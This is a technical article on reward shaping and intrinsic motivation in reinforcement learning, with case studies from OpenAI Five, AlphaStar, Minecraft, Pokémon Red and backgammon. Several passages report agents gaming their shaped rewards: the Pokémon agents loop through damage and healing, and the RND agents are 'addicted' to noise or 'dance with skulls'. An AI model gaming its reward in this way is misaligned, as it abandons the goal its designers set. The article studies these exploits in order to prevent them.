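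A shaping reward can't both match arbitrary advice and guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Once the potential has converged, the shaping reward for each move equals the advice on average, so the agent's expected return is the same as it would be if the advice were added as a plain bonus, which can change the best policy.

Behboudian and colleagues traced the fault to the telescoping sum. From time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), which is minus the potential at that moment, not minus its initial value, so the original conclusion holds only for the first move of training. This leftover term differs between actions, unlike the one from a fixed potential over states.

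The corridor example, with its bonus of 0.3 per right move, shows the effect. For an agent that shuttles back and forth, moving left from cell 3 is worth 0 in the game and about 1.42 in future advice, while moving right is worth 1 in the game and 0.3 in advice. The totals are about 1.42 for left and 1.3 for right, so the agent goes left. Adding the converged potentials, about −1.42 for left and −0.3 for right, to these totals gives the true values of 0 and 1.

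Behboudian and colleagues propose repairing the original method by adding the current potential back. On their two-by-two grid with misleading advice, the original method failed to settle on the shortest path, even when they raised the initial share of random moves from 10% to 30% or 50%. The repaired version found that path, but with helpful advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

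Behboudian and colleagues blame a mismatch in timing. Positive advice makes the potential more and more negative as training goes on. Suppose early shaping rewards raised the estimate for a recommended move by 0.2, and its potential has since fallen to −0.5. Adding the potential back then makes the move look 0.3 worse than it would have without advice. For moves the expert recommended, the repair therefore removes more credit than the agent received. That result led them to give up on the potential and propose PIES.

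### Bonuses for novelty

When nobody has any advice to give, the designer can use an exploration bonus to reward novelty. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic motivation. In a small game, the program counts the visits to each state and pays a bonus such as α/n on the nth visit, where α here sets the size of the bonus. This doesn't work in a game where almost every screen is slightly different, so some methods train a network to predict what will happen next and use its error as the bonus. Random network distillation (RND) simplifies the prediction. A fixed network with random parameters turns each screen into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The second network makes large errors on unfamiliar screens and smaller ones as they become familiar. (Some evolutionary algorithms also select for novelty.)

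Ideally, such a bonus fades without a schedule because the agent runs out of new things to see, but some sources of novelty never run out. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Burda and others in which an agent became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images. The agent could not learn to predict random images, so its prediction error and bonus stayed high. RND is less vulnerable because its target is a fixed function of the screen, but it has caused a different problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once agents had used up the easy novelty, they began to seek out danger, which researchers named "dancing with skulls".

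A bonus can also last forever if the visit counts restart in every episode. Forbes and colleagues work out when such a bonus makes an agent stall. Suppose the agent is one move from a prize of 1 and has visited its current square n times. Waiting for one move earns a bonus of α/(n + 1) but reduces the prize's discounted value by 1 − γ. Waiting is therefore better when n + 1 is less than α/(1 − γ). With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.5, so the agent should never wait. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the limit is 5, so the agent should wait until its fourth visit to take the prize.

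### Paying novelty bonuses back

Forbes and colleagues convert these bonuses so that they no longer affect the best policy. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays each bonus as usual and takes them all back on the last move of the episode. It divides each repayment by γ for every move since the agent received the bonus, which cancels the effect of discounting. In the corridor, an agent that walks straight to the goal and earns 0.1 for each of cells 1, 2 and 3 has collected 0.271 in discounted bonuses. On the last move it repays

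0.1/0.9³ + 0.1/0.9² + 0.1/0.9 = 0.372

which is worth 0.729 × 0.372 = 0.271 from the start.

At any point in the episode, whatever bonuses the agent collects from then on will later be subtracted in full from its reward. The bonuses it has already collected will be subtracted too, but no action can change that amount, so the best action is the same as it would be without bonuses. Forbes and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to a potential-based reward whose potential, except at the end of the episode, is minus the bonuses still to come. The program never has to calculate this potential.

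The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. This is true of visit counts and RND, but not of "empowerment" bonuses, which reward the agent for having many options open. The proof also requires that the episode end. In a corridor with no time limit, an agent that wanders forever never has its bonuses taken back, so if the bonuses are large enough, the best policy would be never to finish.

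Taking bonuses back only at the end of an episode can mislead an agent for a long time. The agent collects small rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end, so it may learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 on the first move of a 1,000-move episode becomes a penalty of about 2,300 on the last. To reduce the problem, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that the bonuses and the amounts taken back are both close to 0 on average. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, add a version that takes each bonus back after a fixed number of moves or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first.

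They tested these methods in DoorKey, a maze on an 8-by-8 grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 moves. The maze gives a reward only for reaching the goal. The agent learned with PPO for 10 million moves and also received a bonus of α/n for each combination of position and whether it held the key, where n is the number of visits to that combination in the current episode. The table shows how many million moves training took to converge and the average episode length at the end of training.

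| Bonus | Converged (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99) | Episode length | Converged (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995) | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| Ordinary | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 2.29 | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 moves | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |

In the harder setting on the right, the agent needed a bonus to learn to reach the goal. With the ordinary bonus, it learned to get there but took longer than necessary, as the stalling condition predicts. With repayment at the end, the fastest route remained the best policy, but the agent hadn't learned it and still took about 51 moves after training. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the repayment came too late for the agent to learn that the bonuses were worthless. If the repayment comes too early, the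 agent learns this before the bonus has helped it explore. In this maze, a delay of ten moves was a good compromise.

Each result seems to come from a single training run on 16 parallel copies of the maze. The significance tests compare episodes within those runs, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

The results of a second experiment were less consistent between the two papers. The agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away, which ordinary Q-learning could manage without a bonus. Forbes and colleagues added a strong RND bonus and made its predictor learn so slowly that the bonus wouldn't run out. In the first paper, the agent with the ordinary bonus had not reached the goal after 4,000 episodes. In the second, which used a different schedule of random moves, it caught up with the others at about that point. The agent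 with no bonus needed only about 500 episodes, and PBIM with the average subtracted learned at a similar rate, so the conversion removed most of the harm from the bonus.

These methods did much worse in a large game. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, a 2025 paper from the same group, tested PBIM, delayed repayment and PIES in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents rarely score without an exploration bonus. None of them beat plain RND, which doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

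The paper argues that full repayment is stricter than necessary. A bonus can favour a worse action without changing the best policy, as long as the advantage it gives that action is no larger than what the action loses in the game. In cell 3 of the corridor, stepping back loses 0.19, so a novelty advantage of up to 0.19 for stepping back is harmless. The paper's method, ADOPS, cuts the bonus for a worse action only by the amount above that limit, and raises the bonus for a best action if novelty would otherwise make it look worse. An agent using ADOPS outperformed one using plain RND. The guarantee requires the true value of each action, but in practice ADOPS uses the agent's own estimates, which are least reliable early in training, when the agent depends most on the bonus.

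## Intermediate rewards in large game-playing systems

The designers of the largest game-playing systems have mostly used added rewards that are not guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. They choose the weights by judgement, train for weeks or months, and check the result by counting wins.

The best-documented example is OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other team's main building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions per hero, so a reward for winning arrives very late. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the system by self-play, in which an agent plays against current and older versions of itself. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games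 against the public, or 99% excluding the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned.

### The reward in OpenAI Five

The true objective was to win against professional players. The training reward had 21 terms, which the developers wrote at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and changed little afterwards. Every hero on a team received 5 for a win and 6 when the team destroyed a barracks, a building whose loss strengthens the attackers' computer-controlled troops. A hero lost 1 for dying and gained 0.006 per unit of gold, so 1,000 gold brought as much reward as a barracks. Some weights corrected for others. Killing an enemy hero also brings gold and experience, which were rewarded separately, so the kill itself had a weight of −0.6 to reduce the total.

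The designers then made three adjustments. The first subtracts the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If all ten heroes gain 1,000 gold, each hero's reward is 6 − 6 = 0. This prevents two copies of the agent from both gaining reward by leaving each other alone and collecting gold, which self-play might otherwise encourage.

The second adjustment multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

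0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. Berner and colleagues introduced this factor because heroes become much more powerful during a game and collect rewards faster. Without it, training would focus on the late game and neglect the opening. It also makes the win count for more relative to everything else as the game goes on.

| Event | Start of game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
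|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Barracks destroyed | 6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 gold gained | 6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Hero's own death | −1 | −0.6 | −0.22 | −0.1 |

At 30 minutes, the reward for destroying a barracks is 6 × 0.216 = 1.3, about a quarter of the reward for winning. A team has six barracks, so destroying all of them at that point would earn 7.8, more than a win.

The table also leaves out discounting, which reduces the value of future wins. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor γ by its horizon, the length of a decision step in seconds divided by 1 − γ. They raised the horizon from one minute to 14 over training. With a one-minute horizon, a win ten minutes away is worth only about 0.0002, so the agent initially learned almost entirely from intermediate rewards. With a 14-minute horizon, the same win is worth about 2.4. OpenAI describes part of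 this change as an increase in half-life, the time it takes a future reward to lose half its value, from 46 seconds to five minutes. When the researchers resumed training a skilled agent with different horizons, longer horizons led to more wins, up to the longest they tried, but with diminishing gains.

The third adjustment shares rewards within a team. If hero i has earned ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

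rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ, the "team spirit", is between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 6 from gold and its teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 4.56 and each teammate receives 0.36. With τ = 1, all five receive 1.2. The team's total is 6 either way, but a low τ makes it easier for each hero to learn from its own actions, and a high τ gives it a reason to help the others.

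The designers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In short test runs, a τ of 0 worked best until the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of about 125, and 0.5 worked best at ratings of 150 and 175. On this skill scale, a random agent scores 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games.

The schedule may have affected which parts of the game the agent could learn. When the researchers trained a second agent from scratch, its skill fell after it began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. When they banned the item, the agent kept improving. In the original run, the Rapier became available only after τ reached 1. Berner and colleagues suggest that, with a lower τ, the item may have made each hero's rewards too variable for the agent to estimate values reliably.

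### Did the reward still favour winning?

Berner and colleagues say that their reward is "modeled loosely after potential-based shaping functions" but that the guarantees do not apply. They don't explain why, though the formula suggests several reasons. The agent keeps its reward for gold even after it spends or loses the gold. The weights also shrink over time without any correction for rewards already received, and nothing sets the potential to 0 at the end of the game.

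The reward for health comes closer to the potential-based form. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a score of

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2

and receives twice any change in this score. Falling from full health to half costs 0.56, and falling from half to zero costs 1.44. If the hero heals again, it regains what it lost, slightly reduced by the time factor. A hero therefore can't profit from repeatedly taking damage and healing.

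Under the published weights, however, gold could give a team that is ahead a reason to delay its win. Suppose the team can finish at 30 minutes or wait another minute, with a 14-minute horizon. Waiting lowers the value of the win by about 0.34. If each hero collects 300 more gold than the enemy average during that minute, the extra gold is worth 300 × 0.006 × 0.216 = 0.39, so the team should wait if only gold and the win count. With a three-minute horizon, waiting would lower the win's value by 1.42, and the team should finish at once. As in the corridor, weaker discounting makes delay more attractive.

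OpenAI Five nevertheless learned to win, sometimes quickly, and one of its two games against the world champions lasted under 21 minutes. The researchers didn't test which features of the reward kept the agent playing to win, so any explanation is an inference. The subtraction prevents both teams from profiting at the same time. Many of the large rewards are for destroying buildings. A team can destroy each building only once, and often has to do so to reach the ancient. The time factor also favours the win late in the game. But the most important safeguard may have been that the researchers judged agents by their win rates against older agents and by games against professionals, so they would have noticed if training had raised the shaped reward and lowered the chance of winning.

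At one stage, the five heroes stayed together in a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fought whoever came towards them. This earned more in the short term but less in the long term, because they gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers then assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent in the wrong lane. Before the time factor reduces it, a minute of this penalty adds up to 9, more than the reward for winning. A later test showed that the lane assignments had made little difference.

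A researcher also discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made the agent better at winning, while its shaped reward stayed about the same. The changed version won about 55% of games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe training had not found this change because it didn't improve the shaped reward. They don't know why setting the numbers to zero helped when random changes to them made the agent worse.

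*Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes a similar reward for a much smaller strategy game. The agent receives 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit it produces and 1 for each resource it gathers, so three combat units earn more than a win. *Gym-μRTS* notes that, as in OpenAI Five, agents can gain more shaped reward from other good behaviour than from winning. The designers avoided a very large reward for winning because, anecdotally, large rewards can make learning worse. They also recorded wins and losses separately, as Knox recommends, so the shaped reward wasn't their only measure of success.

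### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also trained a small version of their Dota 2 agent with a reward only for winning or losing. To their surprise, it reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 to 105 for their hand-written bot, which can beat beginners but not amateurs. The agent needed far more play than one trained with the shaped reward. It played less well at the start of games but learned to coordinate fights near the end, which fits the way credit spreads back from a win in the corridor.

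Self-play probably made this possible. An agent that moves at random in a long single-player game may never win, but when two equally bad copies of an agent play each other, one of them has to win. The reward was therefore no longer rare, though it was still hard to learn from because it arrived after thousands of decisions.

The experiment shows that Dota 2 agents can learn a good deal without intermediate rewards, but not that they could have reached the level of OpenAI Five, which had a rating of 254 when it beat the world champions. The rewards might have only sped up learning, or the agent might have stopped improving without them. An agent trained on wins alone might equally have overtaken one trained with intermediate rewards in a long enough run, since it would have had no other rewards competing with winning.

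The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the rewards on speed, because the researchers gave the win-only agent a horizon of one hour and the comparison agent a horizon of three minutes. The longer horizon made sense, since a win 45 minutes away has 47% of its full value with a one-hour horizon but only about a three-millionth with a three-minute horizon. However, longer horizons can make learning noisier, so the change may have caused some of the slowdown. Both agents also relied on human-written code for some decisions, such as which items to buy.

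### AlphaStar's rewards for following human strategies

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, received intermediate rewards for a different purpose. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar's main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They left this reward undiscounted so that it would reflect the true goal of winning.

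The difficulty was discovering new strategies. A player who has learned to fight with ground units usually does worse at first after switching to aircraft, because building and using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Random exploration is very unlikely to find that sequence, and an agent that tries only part of it learns to avoid aircraft.

Vinyals and colleagues used human games to overcome this problem. They first trained the network to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they often gave it a strategy from one of these recordings and added "pseudo-rewards" for following it. One pseudo-reward measured how closely the agent's build order matched the human player's first 20 buildings and units. It used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. Another compared the units, buildings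 and upgrades that appeared in the agent's game with those in the recording. Each type of pseudo-reward was active 25% of the time.

A reward for copying a player's build order could easily make an agent follow a losing plan. AlphaStar's design limits this risk in two ways. The network receives the chosen strategy as an input, so it can learn to follow a plan when given one and play freely otherwise. The network also estimates the value of winning separately from the value of each pseudo-reward, although training combines them to update the policy. In the final tests, the researchers gave the agent no strategy to follow. It reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

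The researchers tested the different uses of human data in a smaller set-up with one map and one race. They measured skill in Elo points, where a 140-point lead means winning about 69% of games.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for departing from the imitated policy | 1,400 |
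| With human strategies and pseudo-rewards as well | 1,540 |

Most of the gain came from the initial imitation and from the penalty, which discouraged the agent from moving away from human play. The strategies and their pseudo-rewards added 140 points, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the pseudo-rewards from that of giving the network a strategy as input. Because the penalty applies throughout training, it could keep the agent from the best policy if that policy differs from human play, though in this test it helped far more than it hurt.

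### Milestones in Minecraft

Unlike Dota 2 or StarCraft, Minecraft has no final victory, so researchers usually choose a goal such as obtaining a diamond. To get one, the player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, and so on. In the competition that *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) describes, an agent receives a reward each time it obtains the next item in this sequence. The episode ends when the agent gets a diamond, dies or has played for 15 minutes of game time.

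If each milestone brings a reward only the first time, the agent can't collect it in a loop. In the corridor, if the agent gets a bonus for its first visit to each cell, walking straight to the goal is still the best policy, however large the bonus, because that route reaches every cell as early as possible. With one-time rewards, the game's state has to include which bonuses the agent has already received.

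In Minecraft, the fastest way to reach one milestone can make the next harder to reach. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent rewarded for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After making a wooden pickaxe, the agent can get its next reward soonest by digging straight down for stone, but it then leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe. Picking up the table first takes only a few seconds and saves time later, but an agent that has not yet discovered the stone pickaxe has no reason to do so.

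Milestones can also be far apart. Human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The VPT agent therefore first learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, rather than starting from random play (*Interpretability in Action*, 2024). After reinforcement learning with the milestone rewards, it obtained a diamond in 20% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2%.

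*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) shows more clearly what reinforcement learning adds to imitation. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learns a model of the game from recordings and then practises inside the model without playing the real game. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which each agent obtained the item. It compares Dreamer 4 with an agent that uses a similar world model but learns only by imitation, and with a version of the language model Gemma 3 that learned to act from recordings.

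| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, imitation | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| World model, imitation | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Reinforcement learning made little difference for items up to the stone pickaxe, which the imitating agent already obtained in most episodes, but it made a much larger difference for the iron items. The diamond result is weaker evidence because 0.7% is only seven episodes.

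Mirror, a more recent agent, did better without task rewards than several agents trained with them. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) compares it with Dreamer V3 and three other reinforcement learners after about 10 million steps in the game. Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of its episodes and Dreamer V3 in 1.7%, although the older agents had simpler crafting controls and could break blocks faster. Mirror's figure is a rough estimate because it comes from 11 successes in 128 episodes. None of the agents found a diamond. The result suggests that knowledge from videos can replace milestone rewards for much of the route, but the comparison doesn't show how Mirror would have done with those rewards added.

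### Pokémon Red

Milestone rewards alone may not be enough when the agent also has to cross a large map and look after a team. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first 20% of the main story of Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game. The player travels between towns, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in battles against trainers, including the leaders of "gyms". The agents learned with PPO and pressed one button per step.

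They received a reward of 2 for each completed event, such as winning an important battle, and 0.005 for each map square they visited for the first time in an episode. They also received rewards for raising their Pokémon's levels and for restoring lost health. The health reward was 2.5 times the fraction of health each Pokémon regained, so healing one Pokémon from half health to full earned 1.25, as much as visiting 250 new squares.

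Agents received a reward for regaining health but no penalty for losing it, so they could earn more by repeatedly getting hurt and healing. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, one of three possible first Pokémon, did this in a cave on the way to Cerulean City. They fought wild Zubats, which drained health from Bulbasaur while Bulbasaur drained it back, and these battles could last almost forever. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a healing centre to earn another reward. Some other agents stayed near the first town, fought wild Pokémon and went home to the player's mother to heal.

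The table compares agents with different rewards. Each percentage is the share of episodes that reached a given goal, averaged over five training runs. Brock is the first gym leader. Squirtle is the first Pokémon in the standard set-up.

| First Pokémon and reward | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, all rewards | 99% | 85% | 13 | 4,275 |
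| Squirtle, no healing reward | 99% | 91% | 1 | 5,637 |
| Squirtle, no level reward | 95% | 79% | 12 | 4,560 |
| Squirtle, exploration reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0 | 3,284 |
| Squirtle, no exploration reward | 0% | 0% | 0 | 35 |
| Bulbasaur, all rewards | 95% | 0% | 399 | 2,283 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 9 | 4,787 |

With Bulbasaur, removing the healing reward stopped the exploit and let some agents reach Cerulean City. With Squirtle, agents reached the city slightly more often without the reward, but their success against Misty, the next gym leader, fell from 27% to 7%. They had stopped using healing centres, which also serve as restart points after a lost battle, so after a defeat they had to walk back from the first town.

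Rewarding healing and penalizing lost health, as OpenAI Five did, would probably have prevented the healing loop. If losing half of a Pokémon's health carried a penalty of 1.25, getting hurt and then healing would bring no net gain, but healing at a centre would still bring an immediate reward. Pleines and colleagues didn't test this. To guarantee that the health reward didn't change the best policy, the designers would also have to include the discount factor in it and set the potential to 0 at the end of an episode.

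The weight of the exploration reward can greatly affect how agents behave. Without the reward, agents hardly left the starting area. With ten times the usual reward, they avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking, yet visited fewer squares than the standard agents. This may be partly because each completed event adds 2,048 steps to the episode, so agents that progressed in the story had longer to explore. Winning battles also opens new areas.

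Discounting caused a more subtle mistake. In one version, agents chose their first Pokémon themselves and consistently picked Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against Brock. Reaching Squirtle takes one more step. With a discount factor of 0.997, that delay reduces the immediate reward for choosing a Pokémon by 0.3%, or at least 0.006. The reward of 2 for beating Brock comes about 3,000 steps later and is discounted to only 0.0002, so the extra step wouldn't be justified even if Squirtle turned certain defeat into certain victory.

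Agents trained without the level reward completed the most milestones on average, 4.6 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for agents trained with all rewards. Results varied so much between the five training runs that the difference may be due to chance. None of the agents got past the tree that blocks the third gym. To cut it down, a player has to find a particular item, teach a move to a suitable Pokémon and use that move from a menu. Pleines and colleagues conclude that learning this would require another reward, which could create new exploits.

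*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) combines frequent rewards for progress with separate code that detects and discourages loops and repeated button presses. Its agent learns early tasks, such as leaving the player's house and winning the first battle against a rival. Mudireddy and Patibandla report that earlier agents often repeated the same actions, opened menus over and over or wandered without making progress. The added code can address failures that the designers have already seen, but an agent may still find a loop that the code doesn't detect, much as the Bulbasaur agents found a source of reward in battles that looked like ordinary play.

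Language models can have knowledge of a game from their earlier training, which reduces the need to discover each step through rewards. Pleines and colleagues mention an agent, announced by Anthropic in 2025, that could earn the third gym's badge in Pokémon Red, which requires getting past the tree that stopped their own agents. Few details of the agent were public at the time, so we can't tell from its success what rewards from the game itself would add to a language model's training. Gemma 3's Minecraft results don't answer this question either, because that agent learned from recordings.

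## Hand-designed inputs

In the corridor game, shuttling back and forth became the best policy when the agent got a bonus of 0.3 for every move to the right. An extra input can't do that, because it leaves every policy's return the same. It can only change which policies the agent's network can represent and which of them training finds first.

### Adding an input or replacing one

An input that the designer adds to the raw observation removes no policy, because the network can still do whatever it did before by giving the new input a weight of 0. A small network may also become able to do something new. To see how, extend the corridor to nine cells, numbered 0 to 8, with the goal still in cell 4. The agent starts at either end with equal probability, and a right move from cell 8 leaves it where it is. Suppose the program scores each cell it could move to as

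a + b × (cell number)

and picks the one with the higher score. Training can change only a and b. If b is positive, the agent always moves right, and if b is negative, it always moves left, so it can reliably reach the goal from only one end. Now add the distance to the goal as a second input with its own weight. A negative weight on the distance and a weight of 0 on the cell number take the agent straight to the goal from either end.

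Replacing the raw observation is riskier. Suppose the distance is the only input and the network picks a direction instead of scoring cells. Cells 3 and 5 are both at distance 1, but the agent must move right from cell 3 and left from cell 5. The table gives the returns of several policies from each end.

| Input and policy | Start in cell 0 | Start in cell 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell number, walk to the goal | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
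| Distance, always move right | 0.729 | 0 | 0.365 |
| Distance, flip a coin for every move | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Distance with memory, move right and turn round if the distance doesn't fall | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.693 |

A policy that always moves in the same direction at a given distance can win from only one end, however long it trains. Adding memory recovers most of the lost performance, because the agent can move, check whether the distance changed, and work out which side it is on.

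The same input would be enough for a program that knows the rules and scores each cell it could move to. From cell 5, such a program compares a distance of 0 on the left with a distance of 2 on the right. Cells 3 and 5 need different moves but have the same value, so the program doesn't have to tell them apart. The backgammon and checkers programs below work this way. Inputs can harm these programs by making a good position look the same as a bad one.

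### Inputs for the value estimate only

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO usually train a value estimate alongside the policy, and make moves more probable when a game goes better than estimated. The designer can base the value estimate on information that the policy never receives, such as the opponent's cards, and discard the estimate after training.

Suppose the opponent's hidden hand adds 10 to the agent's return or subtracts 10, with equal probability. The better of the agent's two moves adds 1 and the worse adds nothing, and the agent currently picks each half the time. An estimate of the return that ignores the hidden hand is 0.5. With a lucky hand, the better move beats this estimate by 10.5 and the worse move beats it by 9.5, so the method reinforces both. With an unlucky hand, it discourages both. The agent learns to prefer the better move only after the luck averages out over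 many games. An estimate that includes the hidden hand is 10.5 or −9.5, so the better move is always 0.5 above it and the worse move 0.5 below.

The average update is the same with or without the extra input, because the method subtracts an estimate that doesn't depend on which move the agent picked. The extra input therefore reduces noise without changing which policies are possible or what they earn. This only works if the estimate isn't used to choose moves. In Q-learning, the agent uses its estimates to choose moves, so it would come to depend on cards it can't see in a real game.

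AlphaStar gave hidden information to its value estimate but not to its policy, and Berner and colleagues report that this improved training. They call the method promising for Dota 2 but did not use it in OpenAI Five, where one network produces both the policy and the value estimate. They would have had to at least partly separate the two to keep hidden information from the policy.

### Backgammon with and without expert features

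In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers along a track in opposite directions. Landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the far end. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro trained a network to estimate White's chance of winning from any position. The program scored the position after every legal move and chose the move that was best for the side whose turn it was. It learned by playing against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game.

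In the first experiments, the inputs were a simple encoding of the board, mainly the number of checkers at each location. Tesauro later added hand-made features from his earlier program, Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade or the probability that the opponent will hit a checker. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He tested the networks against it and against Gammontool, a program that beginners beat about 40% of the time, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%.

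| Program | Wins against Gammontool | Wins against Neurogammon |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | about 1% | not given |
| Raw board, trained on expert positions | 59.4% | not given |
| Neurogammon | 65% | – |
| Raw board, self-play | 66.2% | 50% |
| Raw board and expert features, self-play | 73% | nearly 60% |

The strongest network used expert features, but it also had 80 hidden units (internal processing nodes) and trained for over 300,000 games, while the best raw-board network had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. Performance rose with both size and training, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the features.

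The raw-board network had partly built its own features. Tesauro found that one hidden unit roughly measured who was ahead in the race, and another measured the prospects of an attack. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), he explains that the networks first learned ideas that a weighted sum of the raw inputs can express, such as that exposed checkers are bad, and later learned ideas that depend on the rest of the board. This suggests that a hand-designed feature can speed up learning by supplying one of these later ideas from the start. For example, if human-written code computes the probability of a hit from the raw inputs, the network can use it with a single weight.

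Extra inputs can also slow learning. Each one adds weights to the network, and the number of training games that Tesauro's networks needed grew roughly in proportion to their number of weights. An agent may also learn to rely on an input that was only correlated with the goal during training.

The version with expert features became TD-Gammon. In 1991 it lost by 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players. A later version, with more training and a two-move search, lost by 7 points over 38 games. The next version lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

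TD-Gammon's expert features gave the network quantities that experts cared about, but self-play determined how much each one mattered, so the program could still disagree with experts. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by exposing a checker in the hope of quickly building a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured separating the two rearmost checkers instead. Some top players tried this in tournaments, and it soon became the near-universal choice.

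Human examples were more limiting. With the same raw inputs, the best self-taught network won 55% of 10,000 games against the best network trained on expert positions. Tesauro suggests that a program imitating experts can end up in complicated positions it can't handle. A self-taught program may miss the expert strategy, but it practices the positions its own strategy leads to.

### Checkers and the piece count

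Samuel's 1959 checkers program scored positions using a weighted sum of features instead of the board itself. Samuel designed the features with help from expert players. Learning could change the weights, but the program couldn't represent anything the features left out. Samuel also found that he had to give it a fixed intermediate goal of being ahead in pieces. The program won a game against a strong player in 1962 but lost eight in a row to the world champion and his challenger in 1968.

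Chellapilla and Fogel used much less human knowledge in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*. The network in their program, later known as Blondie24, received 32 numbers, one for each playable square: 0 for an empty square, 1 for an ordinary piece and K for a king, with a minus sign for the opponent's pieces. The value of K evolved along with the network's 5,046 weights and biases. In each generation, 15 networks each produced one randomly varied copy. All 30 played games against each other, and the 15 with the most points survived. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2.

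The designers helped the network in two ways. They fed the sum of the 32 numbers, which measures who is ahead in pieces, directly to the output. They also added a spatial layer, because a list of 32 numbers doesn't show which squares are next to each other. The layer has 91 nodes, one for every square block of the board from three by three up to the full eight by eight, and each node receives only the squares in its block. Neither addition changed the score, whereas a reward for captures would have.

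After 840 generations, which took six months, Chellapilla and Fogel entered the best network's moves in 165 online games against people. Its rating of about 2,046 put it in the expert class and above 99.61% of the site's rated players.

They then tested whether the piece count could explain this. The network played 14 games against a program that only counted pieces, with both looking eight moves ahead (four per player). The network won 10, drew 3 and lost 1. When both had two minutes per move instead, the simpler program could usually look two moves further, and the network won 8, drew 4 and lost 2. Only the first result is statistically significant. In each test, another program decided the outcome of 12 unfinished games. The network had evidently learned something about position as well as material. But Chellapilla and Fogel didn't evolve a comparable network without the piece count, so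 its effect on learning is unknown. It probably helped most at the beginning, since they observed that the best networks in the first random population relied on it.

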